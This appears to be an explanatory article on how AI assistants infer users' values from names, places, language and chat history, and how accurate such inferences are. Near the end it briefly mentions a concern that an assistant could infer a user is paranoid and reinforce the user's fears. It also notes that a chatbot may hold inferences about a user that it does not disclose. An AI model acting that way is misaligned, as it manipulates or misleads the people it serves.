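# Inferring users' values from demographic and situational signals

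## What does it mean for an AI system to infer a user's values?

Value inference means drawing conclusions about what a person believes, cares about or considers right, using evidence other than what they have said about it. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can do this from a user's name, location, earlier conversations or the language they write in. Its conclusions may then shape an answer before the user has said anything on the subject.

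Suppose a user in Britain asks an assistant where to keep some savings. The name on the account is common among Muslims, but the question does not mention religion. Islamic law forbids paying or charging interest, so the usual list of best interest rates is of no use to some Muslims. MoneyHelper, a guidance service backed by the UK government, describes Sharia-compliant accounts, in which the bank invests deposits in ways consistent with Islamic beliefs and returns part of the profit to the saver. These accounts quote an expected profit rate instead of an interest rate. The assistant must decide whether to suggest them, and the name is its only reason to do so for this user in particular.

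The name is some evidence, though weaker than one might think, because many Muslims have never used an Islamic savings account and many people who want one are not Muslim. Gatehouse Bank's *Islamic and Ethical Finance Consumer Report 2024* surveyed 2,000 people in the UK, half of them Muslim, and found that 53% of the Muslim respondents had used such an account. Gatehouse sells these accounts, so it has a stake in the result, and having used one is only a rough measure of whether someone cares about interest. Among the non-Muslim respondents, 30% would consider switching to an Islamic provider. The Economist's *Why non-Muslims are converting to sharia finance* reports that around one in three customers of Al Rayan Bank, Britain's largest Sharia-compliant retail bank, are non-Muslim, and attributes the appeal to competitive rates.

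### From signal to group to value

Suppose an assistant concludes, after a few exchanges, that a user lives in Texas, is probably Catholic and opposes abortion. Opposing abortion is a value, being Catholic is a group membership, and living in Texas is a circumstance, a fact about the user's situation that can affect the right answer whatever the user believes. For example, when a worker asks whether an employer who pays no overtime is breaking the law, the location determines which law applies. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) therefore included the user's location in every legal question they gave to language models in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*.

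Most value inference reaches the value by way of the group. The assistant picks up a signal, treats it as evidence that the user belongs to a group, and then ascribes to the user a view common in that group. In the savings case the chain runs from the name to Islam to the avoidance of interest. Written as probabilities, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(value | signal) = P(group | signal) × P(value | group) + P(not group | signal) × P(value | not group)

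The formula assumes that the signal has no further bearing on the value once the group is known.

An assistant can go wrong in inferring a user's religion from an address, and again in inferring the user's views from that religion. Catholic News Agency's *Pew data profiles demographics, beliefs, and practices of U.S. Catholics* reports that nearly 20% of US adults call themselves Catholic. An address alone is therefore unlikely to establish a user's religion, and the assistant would need more evidence from the conversation, such as a question about a first communion. The step from Catholicism to a view on abortion is weaker still. In the same Pew Research Center survey, from 2023 and 2024, 59% of US Catholics wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) covered a 2025 survey in which 57% of white Catholics supported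 legal abortion, down from 62% a year earlier. An assistant that assumed Catholic users opposed legal abortion would be wrong about most American Catholics.

Catholics in Texas have leaned the other way. Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion among adults in Texas by religious group*, with data from 2014, found that 55% of the Catholics surveyed there wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be legal. A Texas location is therefore weak evidence about the user's religion and also evidence about what Catholics in that state tend to think. The assumption behind the formula then fails unless one uses the Texan figure instead of the national one.

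Even then, the uncertainty compounds. If the conversation made it 70% likely that the user is Catholic, the chance that the user is a Catholic who wants abortion to be illegal in all or most cases would be 0.7 × 0.55, or about 39%. The total chance that the user holds this view is higher, because they might hold it without being Catholic. The survey questions are also about the law, and a person can think abortion is wrong and still want it to be legal.

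Some inferences about a user's values don't depend on guessing which group the user belongs to. A user who asks for help with a letter against assisted dying has given evidence about their views on abortion, whether or not the system guesses that they belong to a church. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model guessed the user's group, because the wording itself can change the answer. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote requests for advice in African American Vernacular English and separately asked each model to guess the user's race. One small open model, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other models they tested.

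### Kinds of signal

A signal is any observable fact that gives evidence about a user. Demographic signals indicate membership of a group, such as an age band, nationality or religion. Situational signals come from the circumstances of use, such as the place, time, device, language of the query and conversation history. The two overlap, since the language of a question typed in Polish is situational but also hints at the user's nationality.

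Assistants often have the user's name without having asked for it in the current conversation. ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts over from earlier chats, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reported that the user's name was the most common single entry, available in about 15% of a user's chats at the time. A name works as a signal only because people who share it tend to have other things in common. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used North Carolina's voter records to find names that suggested a particular age, gender or ethnicity, and kept a name only if 90% of the people with it shared the trait. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) examined the cultural assumptions that models make from names when users ask for suggestions. But people get their names from their parents or a spouse's family,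 so a name may not match the religion a person practises.

Even spelling can be a signal. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) opens with the question of what color a football is. The American spelling "color" suggests that the user has a brown ball in mind, while "colour" suggests a black and white one. The choice of language may matter more, and *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) studies how it affects the advice models give about personal relationships.

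Conversation history is the most varied source. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used invented dialogues in which each of five user turns contained one cue to the user's group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but none named the group. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used real histories, which are messier. A chatbot inferred people's political views from their conversations with it, and those people then rated the result. In one sample reply, the chatbot inferred that a user was a pragmatic centrist from their attention to health details and scientific evidence. In another, it declined to answer, saying that the conversation supported no reasonable inference about politics.

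Signals also differ in directness, meaning how much one has to assume to infer a value from them. A surname alone requires many more assumptions than a stated opinion on a related topic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something like this difference in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, guess the party of self-declared Republicans and Democrats from their posts on the site Debate.org. They scored the guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would score about 0.5 in this test. The model scored 0.750 on posts about politics and 0.742 on posts about religion, but did worse on posts about sport, music, fashion or films.

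A model may reach no conclusion about a user when it has only the least direct signals. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the user behind a request as "Black", "White" or "Unknown". The model chose "Black" 99.3% of the time when a stored note described the user as Black, 9% to 36% of the time when it had only a first name typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time when it had only earlier conversations by Black users. These figures concern race, and inferring a user's race is only the first step toward inferring their values. As Weeber and colleagues point out, explicit notes are less likely to occur in real use than names and conversation histories, so an assistant usually has to rely on the weaker signals.

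### Base rates, stereotypes and statistical discrimination

The base rate is the share of a group that holds a given value. For example, 59% of US Catholics support legal abortion. Individual evidence is about the particular person, such as a view they have stated or a choice they have made. If the saver had asked last week which bank pays the most interest, the assistant would learn more from that request than from the name.

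A stereotype is a generalization about a group that someone applies to its members. People disagree about whether it must also be false or harmful. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) makes error part of the definition by describing stereotypes as overgeneralizations about an individual based on a demographic group. By that definition, an assistant that assumes every user with a Muslim name avoids paying or receiving interest is stereotyping, but one that gives the possibility roughly the weight the base rate supports is not. By the wider definition, both are stereotyping, and what is wrong with stereotyping remains a separate question.

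Statistical discrimination is a term from labour economics. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, apply it to decision-makers who use people's observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that affect the outcome. For example, an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be may rely on a belief about the average productivity of people of the applicant's race or sex. Unlike older accounts based on prejudice, the theory does not require hostility towards the group.

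Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, whose papers of 1972 and 1973 founded the field, explained the resulting inequality in different ways. Phelps assumed that groups already differ, either in average productivity or in how reliably a test measures it, so an employer who combines test results with group averages treats applicants with equal results unequally. Arrow explained how inequality can arise even between groups that start out alike. If employers expect few members of one group to have skills, and checking costs money, they offer that group less. Its members then have less reason to train, so fewer of them gain skills, as employers expected.

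The assistant in the savings case resembles the employer because it has the user's name but no direct information about their values, and asking takes effort. If it answers the same question differently for two people because of an assumption about Muslims on average, that is statistical discrimination in the economists' sense. The analogy is limited because the assistant offers suggestions, not wages, and values do not rank from worse to better as productivity does. Calling this statistical discrimination also does not settle whether the assistant has wronged anyone.

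Implicit personalization is the change in the answer itself, when an assistant adjusts it to traits that the system has inferred and the user has not stated. Jin and colleagues put this in causal terms. A request carries a meaning and also hints at the writer's background. Implicit personalization occurs if, with the meaning held fixed, there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which the model's possible responses have different probabilities:

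P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

B is the background, Y is the response, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the background instead of observing it. Jin and colleagues could not set the background inside the model, so they rewrote the same question in the style of another group and compared the answers.

The definition excludes tailoring to what users have said about themselves. In the experiments in *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, the models drew on questionnaire answers and summaries of earlier conversations, and were instructed not to speculate further about the participants. *Tailored to you* calls adjustment to inferred traits "second-order personalising". But an assistant can still infer values from what a user has stated. If it recommends interest-free accounts because a user wrote "I am Muslim" in a profile, it has inferred a value from a stated group membership.

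### Why systems infer at all

People seldom state their values when they ask for something, such as help choosing a savings account. A system can ask users about their values or let them write a description, but this takes time that many will not want to spend on a small request. The other option is to infer the values. *Learning Implicit User Profiles for Personalized Retrieval-Based Chatbot* (2021) uses profiles learned from dialogue history rather than explicit ones because they are more accessible and flexible. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that older systems asked users for their characteristics or extracted facts and stored them, whereas current language models pick up traits from cues in the text without being asked to.

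A relevant guess can also help. Weeber and colleagues are mostly concerned with bias, but they cite evidence that tailoring answers to a user's demographic group makes them more helpful. Declining to guess also does not make an assistant neutral. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested models on everyday ethical questions and scored their answers for religious content. The average score was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the answers to some questions had no religious content even though people strongly expected it. In the savings case, an assistant that ignores the name and lists only interest-bearing accounts has in effect assumed that the user does not object to interest.

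### Accuracy, use and permissibility

Whether a guess about a user's values is accurate, how the assistant uses it, and whether it was permissible to make or use it are separate questions. Suppose a user asks about savings accounts, and the assistant correctly guesses from their name that they are an observant Muslim. The assistant could use the guess well, by adding a line about interest-free accounts to the ordinary list, or badly, by dropping every other account without saying so. Even a user who was glad of the extra line might object that they never asked the assistant to infer their religion from their name.

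Jin and colleagues separate the causal question of whether implicit personalization occurs from the moral question of whether it should. The model may have inferred the user's traits correctly in all three of the following examples, but they judge the effects differently. They consider it good for the user when a model adapts to American or British English, and bad when a model serves students differently according to their apparent social class. When a model adapts to people who believe misinformation, they expect the user to be pleased and society to be worse off.

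## How much do a name, a place, a language or a history reveal about someone's values?

A name, a location or a language usually reveals little about a particular user's values. The user's past statements and choices reveal more, though some things are much easier to guess than others. People's posts about science or health often reveal which party they support, but their economic views are hard to predict even from their answers to a long questionnaire on other topics.

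### What a name adds

Suppose that a name indicates a certain group with probability 0.8, that 60% of the group hold some value, and that 30% of other people hold it too. With these invented figures, the chance that a user with this name holds the value is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

An assistant that assumed every user with this name held the value would be wrong about 46% of them, even though the name usually indicates the group correctly and most of the group hold the value.

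The name still carries some information. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, the chance for a user picked at random is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33, so learning the name raises it by 21 percentage points. Rewriting the calculation shows what limits the increase:

P(value | name) = 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3)

The bracket contains the difference between how common the value is in the group and how common it is among everyone else. A name that identified the group with certainty would raise the multiplier from 0.8 to 1, but the result would still be only 0.60. If the value were equally common in the group and among everyone else, the name would be no evidence of the value, however reliably it identified the group.

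Evidence about the individual has no such limit. Suppose that people who hold the value are four times as likely as others to make a particular request. If the assistant didn't know the user's name, one such request would raise the chance from 0.33 to 0.66, which is higher than the name alone raised it. The name and the request together would raise it to 0.82, provided the request is equally strong evidence whatever the user's name.

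### Places and the people who live in them

A location can also supply a base rate, such as the share of a town's voters who chose one party. But assuming that a pattern across places holds across people is a mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic demonstration that a pattern across places can be the reverse of the pattern among individuals. In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, a correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. When Robinson compared the 48 states by their percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents, the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have a smaller share of illiterate residents.

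Figures for areas can also exaggerate a real link. In the same census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine large regions. These correlations can differ because an area's totals don't determine which residents have which trait. If 10% of a state's residents are immigrants and 10% are illiterate, the two groups may be the same people or may not overlap.

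Robinson derived an equation that connects the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it reads:

r = η₁ η₂ rₑ + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, rₑ is the correlation across areas, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within an area. Each η (eta) measures how strongly one of the two traits clusters by area, from 0 if every area has the same average to 1 if everyone in an area is alike. If a tenth of the variation in income and a tenth of the variation in some value lie between countries, each η is the square root of 0.1, so the correlation across countries gets a weight of 0.1 and the correlation within countries gets 0.9. Even a correlation of 0.9 across countries would then add only 0.09 to the correlation among individuals.

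*Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (Gelman, Shor and colleagues, 2007) found that in US presidential elections from 1968 to 2004, richer states increasingly favored the Democrats, but richer voters still leaned Republican. In 2004 exit polls, George W. Bush had the support of 36% of voters with incomes under $15,000 and 62% of those with incomes over $200,000. Both patterns could hold because income varies far more within states than average income does between them.

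Gelman and colleagues also found that the link between income and voting depended on the state. In poor states, rich people were much more likely than poor people to vote Republican, but in rich states such as Connecticut, income had almost no correlation with the vote. At the time, signs of wealth in a user's messages would have helped an assistant guess the user's party in Mississippi, but hardly at all in Connecticut. The data end in 2004, so an assistant that relied on the same pattern today could be using outdated as well as imprecise evidence.

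### Differences within and between countries

People often speak of national cultures, so an assistant might seem able to infer something about a user's values from their country. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) tested how much values differ between countries. They used three sets of survey data, which measured values in different ways and together covered about 169,000 people. One set came from students and teachers in 67 countries, another from representative samples in 19 European countries, and the largest from 62 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire.

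People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about value priorities. Values related to autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high almost everywhere. Only conformity values showed the pattern we would expect if people got a shared outlook from their culture. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

When countries agree this closely, a user's values are easy to guess, but knowing the user's country barely improves the guess. An assistant that assumes a Japanese user cares about autonomy will usually be right, but it would usually be right about a Brazilian user too. In the name calculation, this means the gap in the bracket is close to zero.

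People who share broad priorities can still disagree about specific questions, and much of that disagreement lies within countries. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in the World Values Survey using entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. Nearly half of the questions had an entropy above 1.0 among American respondents. For comparison, answers to a question with an entropy of 1.09 were spread almost evenly over the options. Using a random forest, a standard prediction method, the paper also found that religion, income or occupation predicted the answers for some values much better than country did.

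The language of a query is even weaker evidence when the assistant uses it to guess the user's country. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles, so the assistant may apply figures from the wrong country. Even if it guesses correctly, it has only a base rate for a country whose people may disagree with each other.

### Demographics compared with past judgments

The name calculation used invented figures. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, by Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), directly measures what demographics reveal about people's judgments. It compares three kinds of information about a person: demographics, a sample of ratings the person has already given, and a value profile. To produce the value profile, a language model reads those ratings and writes a short description of values that might explain them. A second model then uses one of the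 three kinds of information to predict how the person will rate something new.

For example, one question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The second model put a 92% probability on "moral" when given a profile that emphasized individual liberty, and a 94% probability on "immoral" when given one that put the collective good above individual needs.

The ratings came from six datasets covering opinions in a US survey, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgments, political opinions in the UK, and preferences between chatbot answers. The UK and chatbot datasets had fewer than 10,000 ratings each and gave noisy results, so Sorensen and colleagues concentrated on the other four, which had between 37,000 and 731,000. For each kind of information, they trained a separate copy of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They repeated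 this with five random splits.

They measured the result as usable information, which is the improvement in prediction that comes from knowing something about the rater:

usable information = average of [log P(rating | question, information about the rater) − log P(rating | question)]

If the model gives the rating that someone chose a probability of 0.5 without any information about them and 0.6 with it, the gain for that rating is log₂(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.26 bits. The average gain can be negative if the information misleads the model. The measure counts only "usable" information, meaning what this particular model can extract, so a small gain from demographics could mean that they contain little information or that the model used them poorly.

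Past ratings improved predictions the most, followed by value profiles and then demographics. Both past ratings and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, significantly improved predictions in all four large datasets. These profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they were based on. Profiles written by smaller models were less reliable and did not significantly improve predictions on toxicity.

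Demographics generally gave a small gain that was not statistically significant, even when the model received all the demographic facts at once (18 per rater in the hate speech dataset). The exception was the US survey, where demographics did better than the profiles. That survey's questions were largely political, and its demographic facts included political affiliation, which is closer to a stated opinion than age or region is. The result therefore doesn't show that facts like age and region predict political views well.

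Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few clusters, each with a single shared profile. In the toxicity dataset, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information. Raters in one tolerated offensive language, while those in the other reacted strongly to negativity. When the researchers formed four clusters, they cut almost evenly across every demographic group. In the US survey, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the sorting used no demographic data. So people do fall into types, but those types match demographic groups only on some subjects.

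The weak result for demographics is tentative because the data are limited. The toxicity dataset had many ratings but only 160 raters, so the model had to learn how demographics relate to judgments from about 80 people. The moral dataset had no demographics at all, and its "raters" were values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as if they were people giving ratings. The strongest evidence therefore comes from the hate speech and toxicity datasets, which concern a narrow kind of judgment.

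A profile that predicts someone's ratings well may still describe the wrong values, because different values can lead to the same ratings. Partly for this reason, Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people write or correct their own profiles.

### Where demographics do help

Other researchers have found demographics somewhat more useful, especially when combined with other evidence. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022, predict individual people's answers to Pew surveys on 15 topics, such as guns, privacy and family. They sampled 100 people per topic and set aside a fifth of each person's answers as past opinions.

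| Information about the person | Exact answer correct | Correct after merging similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Eight relevant past opinions | 52% | 68% |
| Demographics and eight relevant past opinions | 53% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight relevant past opinions | 54% | 70% |

Combining everything gave the best result. Demographics and ideology added about two percentage points to the nine gained from past opinions alone. "Ideology" here means party and self-described political leaning, so the 47% in the second row reflects more than facts like age and region. When Hwang and colleagues added only those facts to the past opinions, exact accuracy rose by one point, which is within the margin of error. The relevance of the past opinions mattered more than their number, since three on closely related questions gave 51%,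 almost as much as eight.

People with the same demographics often disagree. Hwang and colleagues paired respondents who matched on demographics and scored how much their answers agreed, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores clustered around 0.5. In one example, two Asian women who were both political independents disagreed about whether violent video games contribute much to gun violence.

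Demographics matter more when there is no direct evidence. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had language models write profiles of 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries, based on their survey answers. Another model then used each profile to fill in the questionnaire again as that person. Its answers were in the right range 90.78% of the time with demographics in the profile and 90.54% without them. Since the model had a summary of the person's answers, this mostly tests whether the profile preserved them.

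In the harder test, the model had to infer answers about one area of values, such as religion or migration, from a profile covering only the other twelve. Accuracy fell to 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without them. Demographics added 2.6 points in this test, compared with 0.24 when the model had the answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that demographics guide the model towards a plausible answer when it lacks better information.

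Values also predicted demographics poorly. When Wang and colleagues removed the demographics and had the model reconstruct them from a person's values, average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the UK. Country was the easiest to recover. Education and age were much harder, and accuracy for education in India was only 7.5%.

Zhu and colleagues make a stronger argument for demographics. They accept that country alone is too crude, but argue that detailed combinations of traits can pick out groups whose members agree. Their profiles combine 11 facts, including country, age, income, occupation, education, religion and language. If people with the same profile answered a question differently, the researchers discarded that combination of profile and question. They trained models on the remaining combinations, using 16 questions about values. The best model, based on Qwen3-8B, predicted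 48.6% of answers exactly for profiles it had not seen in training. Its wrong answers were often close, and its predictions were off by an average of about 16% of the scale's length.

The agreement within these groups means little for most of the samples, because only about a third shared a profile with anyone else. Each of the others was a group of one respondent, so no disagreement was possible. Filtering out disagreement also made the task easier than predicting the answers of ordinary people, yet the model was still wrong slightly more than half the time. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, did almost as well, with 48.5% accuracy. All the models in this comparison received the demographic facts, so it doesn't show how much those facts contributed to their accuracy.

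### Likes and conversations

People's behavior reveals more about them as individuals than their demographics do. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel gave the best-known demonstration in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, which were public by default at the time, and compressed them into 100 statistical components. A simple regression model then predicted each person's traits from these components. It scored 85% at distinguishing Democrats from Republicans and 82% at distinguishing Christians from Muslims.

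These scores measure how often the model ranks a pair of people in the right order, not the share of people it classified correctly. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, the model has an 85% chance of ranking them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference matters when one group is small. In the sample for religion, 90% were Christian and 10% were Muslim. A score of 82% is roughly what one would expect from a model that finds three quarters of the Muslims and wrongly flags a quarter of the Christians as Muslim. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 75 Muslims and 225 Christians, so three quarters of the people it flagged would be Christian.

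Most of the useful Likes had no obvious connection to the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as liking Britney Spears. People who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats. Even a single random Like gave some information, and each additional Like improved the predictions by less.

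The 2013 model needed thousands of labeled examples to learn such associations. Language models already contain many of them, and an assistant can use the user's own words. Lee and colleagues, who found on Debate.org that some topics reveal more about party than others, also studied Reddit. They selected about 2,000 users whose comments had won approval in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats, and collected up to 100 recent comments from each. GPT-4o then guessed each user's party without any training on the task.

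The guesses became more accurate when Lee and colleagues combined several texts by the same person. On Reddit, GPT-4o's F1 score for posts outside politics rose from 0.606 with a single text to 0.799 with several. The combined score on Debate.org was 0.685, and chance was about 0.5. Posts about politics gave 0.829 on Reddit, so users revealed almost as much when they wrote about other topics. The results held up when the researchers removed texts that might have contained political content despite their topic.

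Lee and colleagues also had the model rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Guesses with the lowest rating were no better than chance, while those with the highest scored above 0.8. For most combinations of model and text, the best method was to take a vote among only the most confident guesses about each user. On Debate.org, this used just 30% of each user's non-political texts. A conversation about films may contain no clue to the user's politics until it turns to a subject that has become partisan, such as Tesla or Taylor Swift.

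These scores probably overstate what an assistant could learn about a typical user. Everyone in the data was a Republican or a Democrat, in nearly equal numbers, and the Reddit users were active enough in partisan forums to earn other members' approval. Many users of an assistant have weaker political views or none that fit a party, and many live outside the United States. But models newer than GPT-4o may infer more from the same text. Better models can't infer more from a name, because the limit is how much people with that name differ from one another.

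### Which values are easiest to guess

Guessing someone's party is also easier than guessing what they care about. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) draws on a month of web browsing or phone use from 7,633 Americans who had filled in questionnaires about their moral views. Its models reached 90% for gender and 70% for Democrat against Republican, on the same kind of score used in the study of Facebook Likes.

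For moral views, the task was to predict whether a person scored high or low on each of five concerns. Predictions scored 67% for purity, 66% for authority, 63% for loyalty, 62% for care and 58% for fairness. Those for broader personal values, such as universalism and security, scored around 60%. The clues were often unsurprising. For example, using Bible apps indicated a concern with purity, and visiting an animal rescue site indicated a concern with care. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that moral views show only on particular occasions, which a list of visited websites may not capture. They recorded only the names of the sites, not the pages, so they could not tell what anyone had read there.

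Wang and colleagues found similar differences when they removed one area of values at a time. Given demographics and twelve other areas, the model was right 71% of the time about security, 68% about religion and 67% about ethical norms. It was right only 47% of the time about corruption and migration, and 46% about economics. Accuracy also varied by country, from 49% in Kenya to 68% in Britain.

The model was most accurate on topics where people mostly agree, such as ethical norms, and least accurate where opinion is divided, such as economics. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can do well by predicting that answer for everyone, so high accuracy in this test does not always mean that the evidence revealed something about the individual. The questions where a guess about a particular user would be most useful tend to be the hardest to guess.

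A name, a place or a language is most informative when the group it indicates differs clearly from other people on the value in question. Supporters of different parties differ clearly on political questions, but a name or a language seldom reveals someone's party. People of different nationalities rarely differ as clearly, except possibly on conformity. Nonpolitical conversations can reveal someone's party, and browsing roughly indicates how much someone cares about purity or authority but reveals very little about fairness. On economic questions, the user's own earlier answers help most, and the other evidence is poor. When the profiles used by Wang and colleagues included what a respondent had said about economics, the model's accuracy on that subject rose from 46% to 78%.

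## How does an AI assistant form a picture of what a user believes?

Within a conversation, an assistant's language model processes everything the user has written, and its internal state can come to reflect the user's traits. Across conversations, the assistant depends on stored text, such as notes about the user, summaries of old chats or the user's emails, which the system passes to the model when it seems relevant.

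What a model can infer about a user can differ from what the system stores and what the chatbot tells the user. For example, the system might store only a note that a user is planning a first communion. The model could infer a religion from that note, but the chatbot might never mention religion unless the user asked. Researchers have usually measured only one of the three at a time.

### Why predicting text rewards tracking the writer

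A language model first learns by predicting text, one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to everything that could come next, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

Different people continue the same sentence differently, which makes clues about the writer useful. If *a* stands for a type of author, the ideal prediction is a sum over all the types:

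P(next word | text) = Σ P(a | text) × P(next word | text, a)

Suppose, using invented figures, that after "On Sunday we all went to", Catholic writers continue with "Mass" 20% of the time and other writers 1% of the time. If the model gives the writer a 20% chance of being Catholic, it should give "Mass" a probability of 4.8%. If earlier sentences about a parish school raise that chance to 80%, the probability of "Mass" rises to 16.2%. When the next word is "Mass", this reduces the training penalty from about 4.4 bits to 2.6. Training therefore favors any internal calculation that infers the writer's religion, even though nobody has labeled it.

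The formula describes what a perfect predictor would achieve, but a network could get close in more than one way. It might represent the writer as "probably Catholic" once and use that for many predictions. It might also learn thousands of separate links between words, such as one from "parish" to "Mass", without representing the writer. Both would lower the penalty and produce much the same outputs.

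Developers later train the model to behave as an assistant, and the user's messages take the place of the passage. The model can still use the associations it learned earlier. In the party-guessing test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.624 on those from Reddit. The best conventional classifiers, which unlike GPT-4o had been trained on labeled examples, scored 0.612 and 0.579.

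### Looking for a user model inside the network

As a model processes a message, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a trait that a person either has or lacks, a linear probe calculates:

P(trait) = σ(w · h + b)

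Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers collect conversations with users whose trait they know, run them through the model, and adjust w and b until the probe's output matches the labels. They then test the probe on new conversations. If it predicts the trait well, the activations contain that information in an easy-to-extract form.

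In 2024, Chen and colleagues used this method to look for a user model in Llama2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which reanalyzes their data, describes two sets of probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The first set, which read the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, was 94% to 98% accurate. The second, which read them at the end of the user's own message, was 91% to 96% accurate. Chen and colleagues also used the second set for steering, which means shifting the activations in the direction a probe associates with a trait and observing how the answers change.

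The researchers then built a dashboard that showed people the model's inferences about them during a chat and let them change those inferences. Across 19 participants, the inferences' average accuracy rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversation went on. Seeing the inferences may have led participants to adjust what they wrote.

The probes' high scores are weak evidence of a user model. *How High Is 0.6?* trained a classifier only on the wording of the conversations (single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters). The classifier used no language model, yet it predicted every trait almost as well as the probes did, because the users in the original data were language models playing a role and their wording revealed that role. Using only the users' side of the conversation, the classifier scored between 91% and 98%. The first set of probes scored slightly higher than this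 on age, gender and socioeconomic status but lower on education, and the second set scored lower on all four traits.

A probe that detects "older user" in such data may be detecting only the words that an older character uses. Llama2Chat-13B may still have had a user model, but to find out, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. None of the four traits is a value, so even a perfect result wouldn't have shown whether the model represented what users believe.

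Interventions are better evidence than probes because they test whether the model uses the information. According to *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Neplenbroek and colleagues found demographic information in a model's activations and could manipulate it causally. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a decoder, a second language model that takes the first model's activations as input and describes the user in words instead of using a fixed list of traits. The decoder's descriptions predicted how the first model would behave after the researchers edited specific parts of its internal processing. One of their concerns is that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

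The decoder also recovered more than asking the model directly did. A chatbot's activations can therefore contain information about the user that it doesn't report. When a chatbot declines to guess a user's politics, as in the sample reply from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the model may still have inferred something.

### What models can infer from ordinary text

Researchers can also ask a model to guess, without examining its activations. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and 2016. They asked the models to infer each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time overall, with 98% accuracy for sex, 86% for location and 63% for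 income.

The clues could be small. In one example, a user complained about an intersection where they always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the user lived in Melbourne, where this maneuver is common.

Staab and colleagues had no independent record of who the users were. They read the profiles themselves, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and labeled what they could infer with reasonable certainty, which gave 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on the quarter of the facts that those readers could infer. The comments may have revealed little to anyone about the other three quarters.

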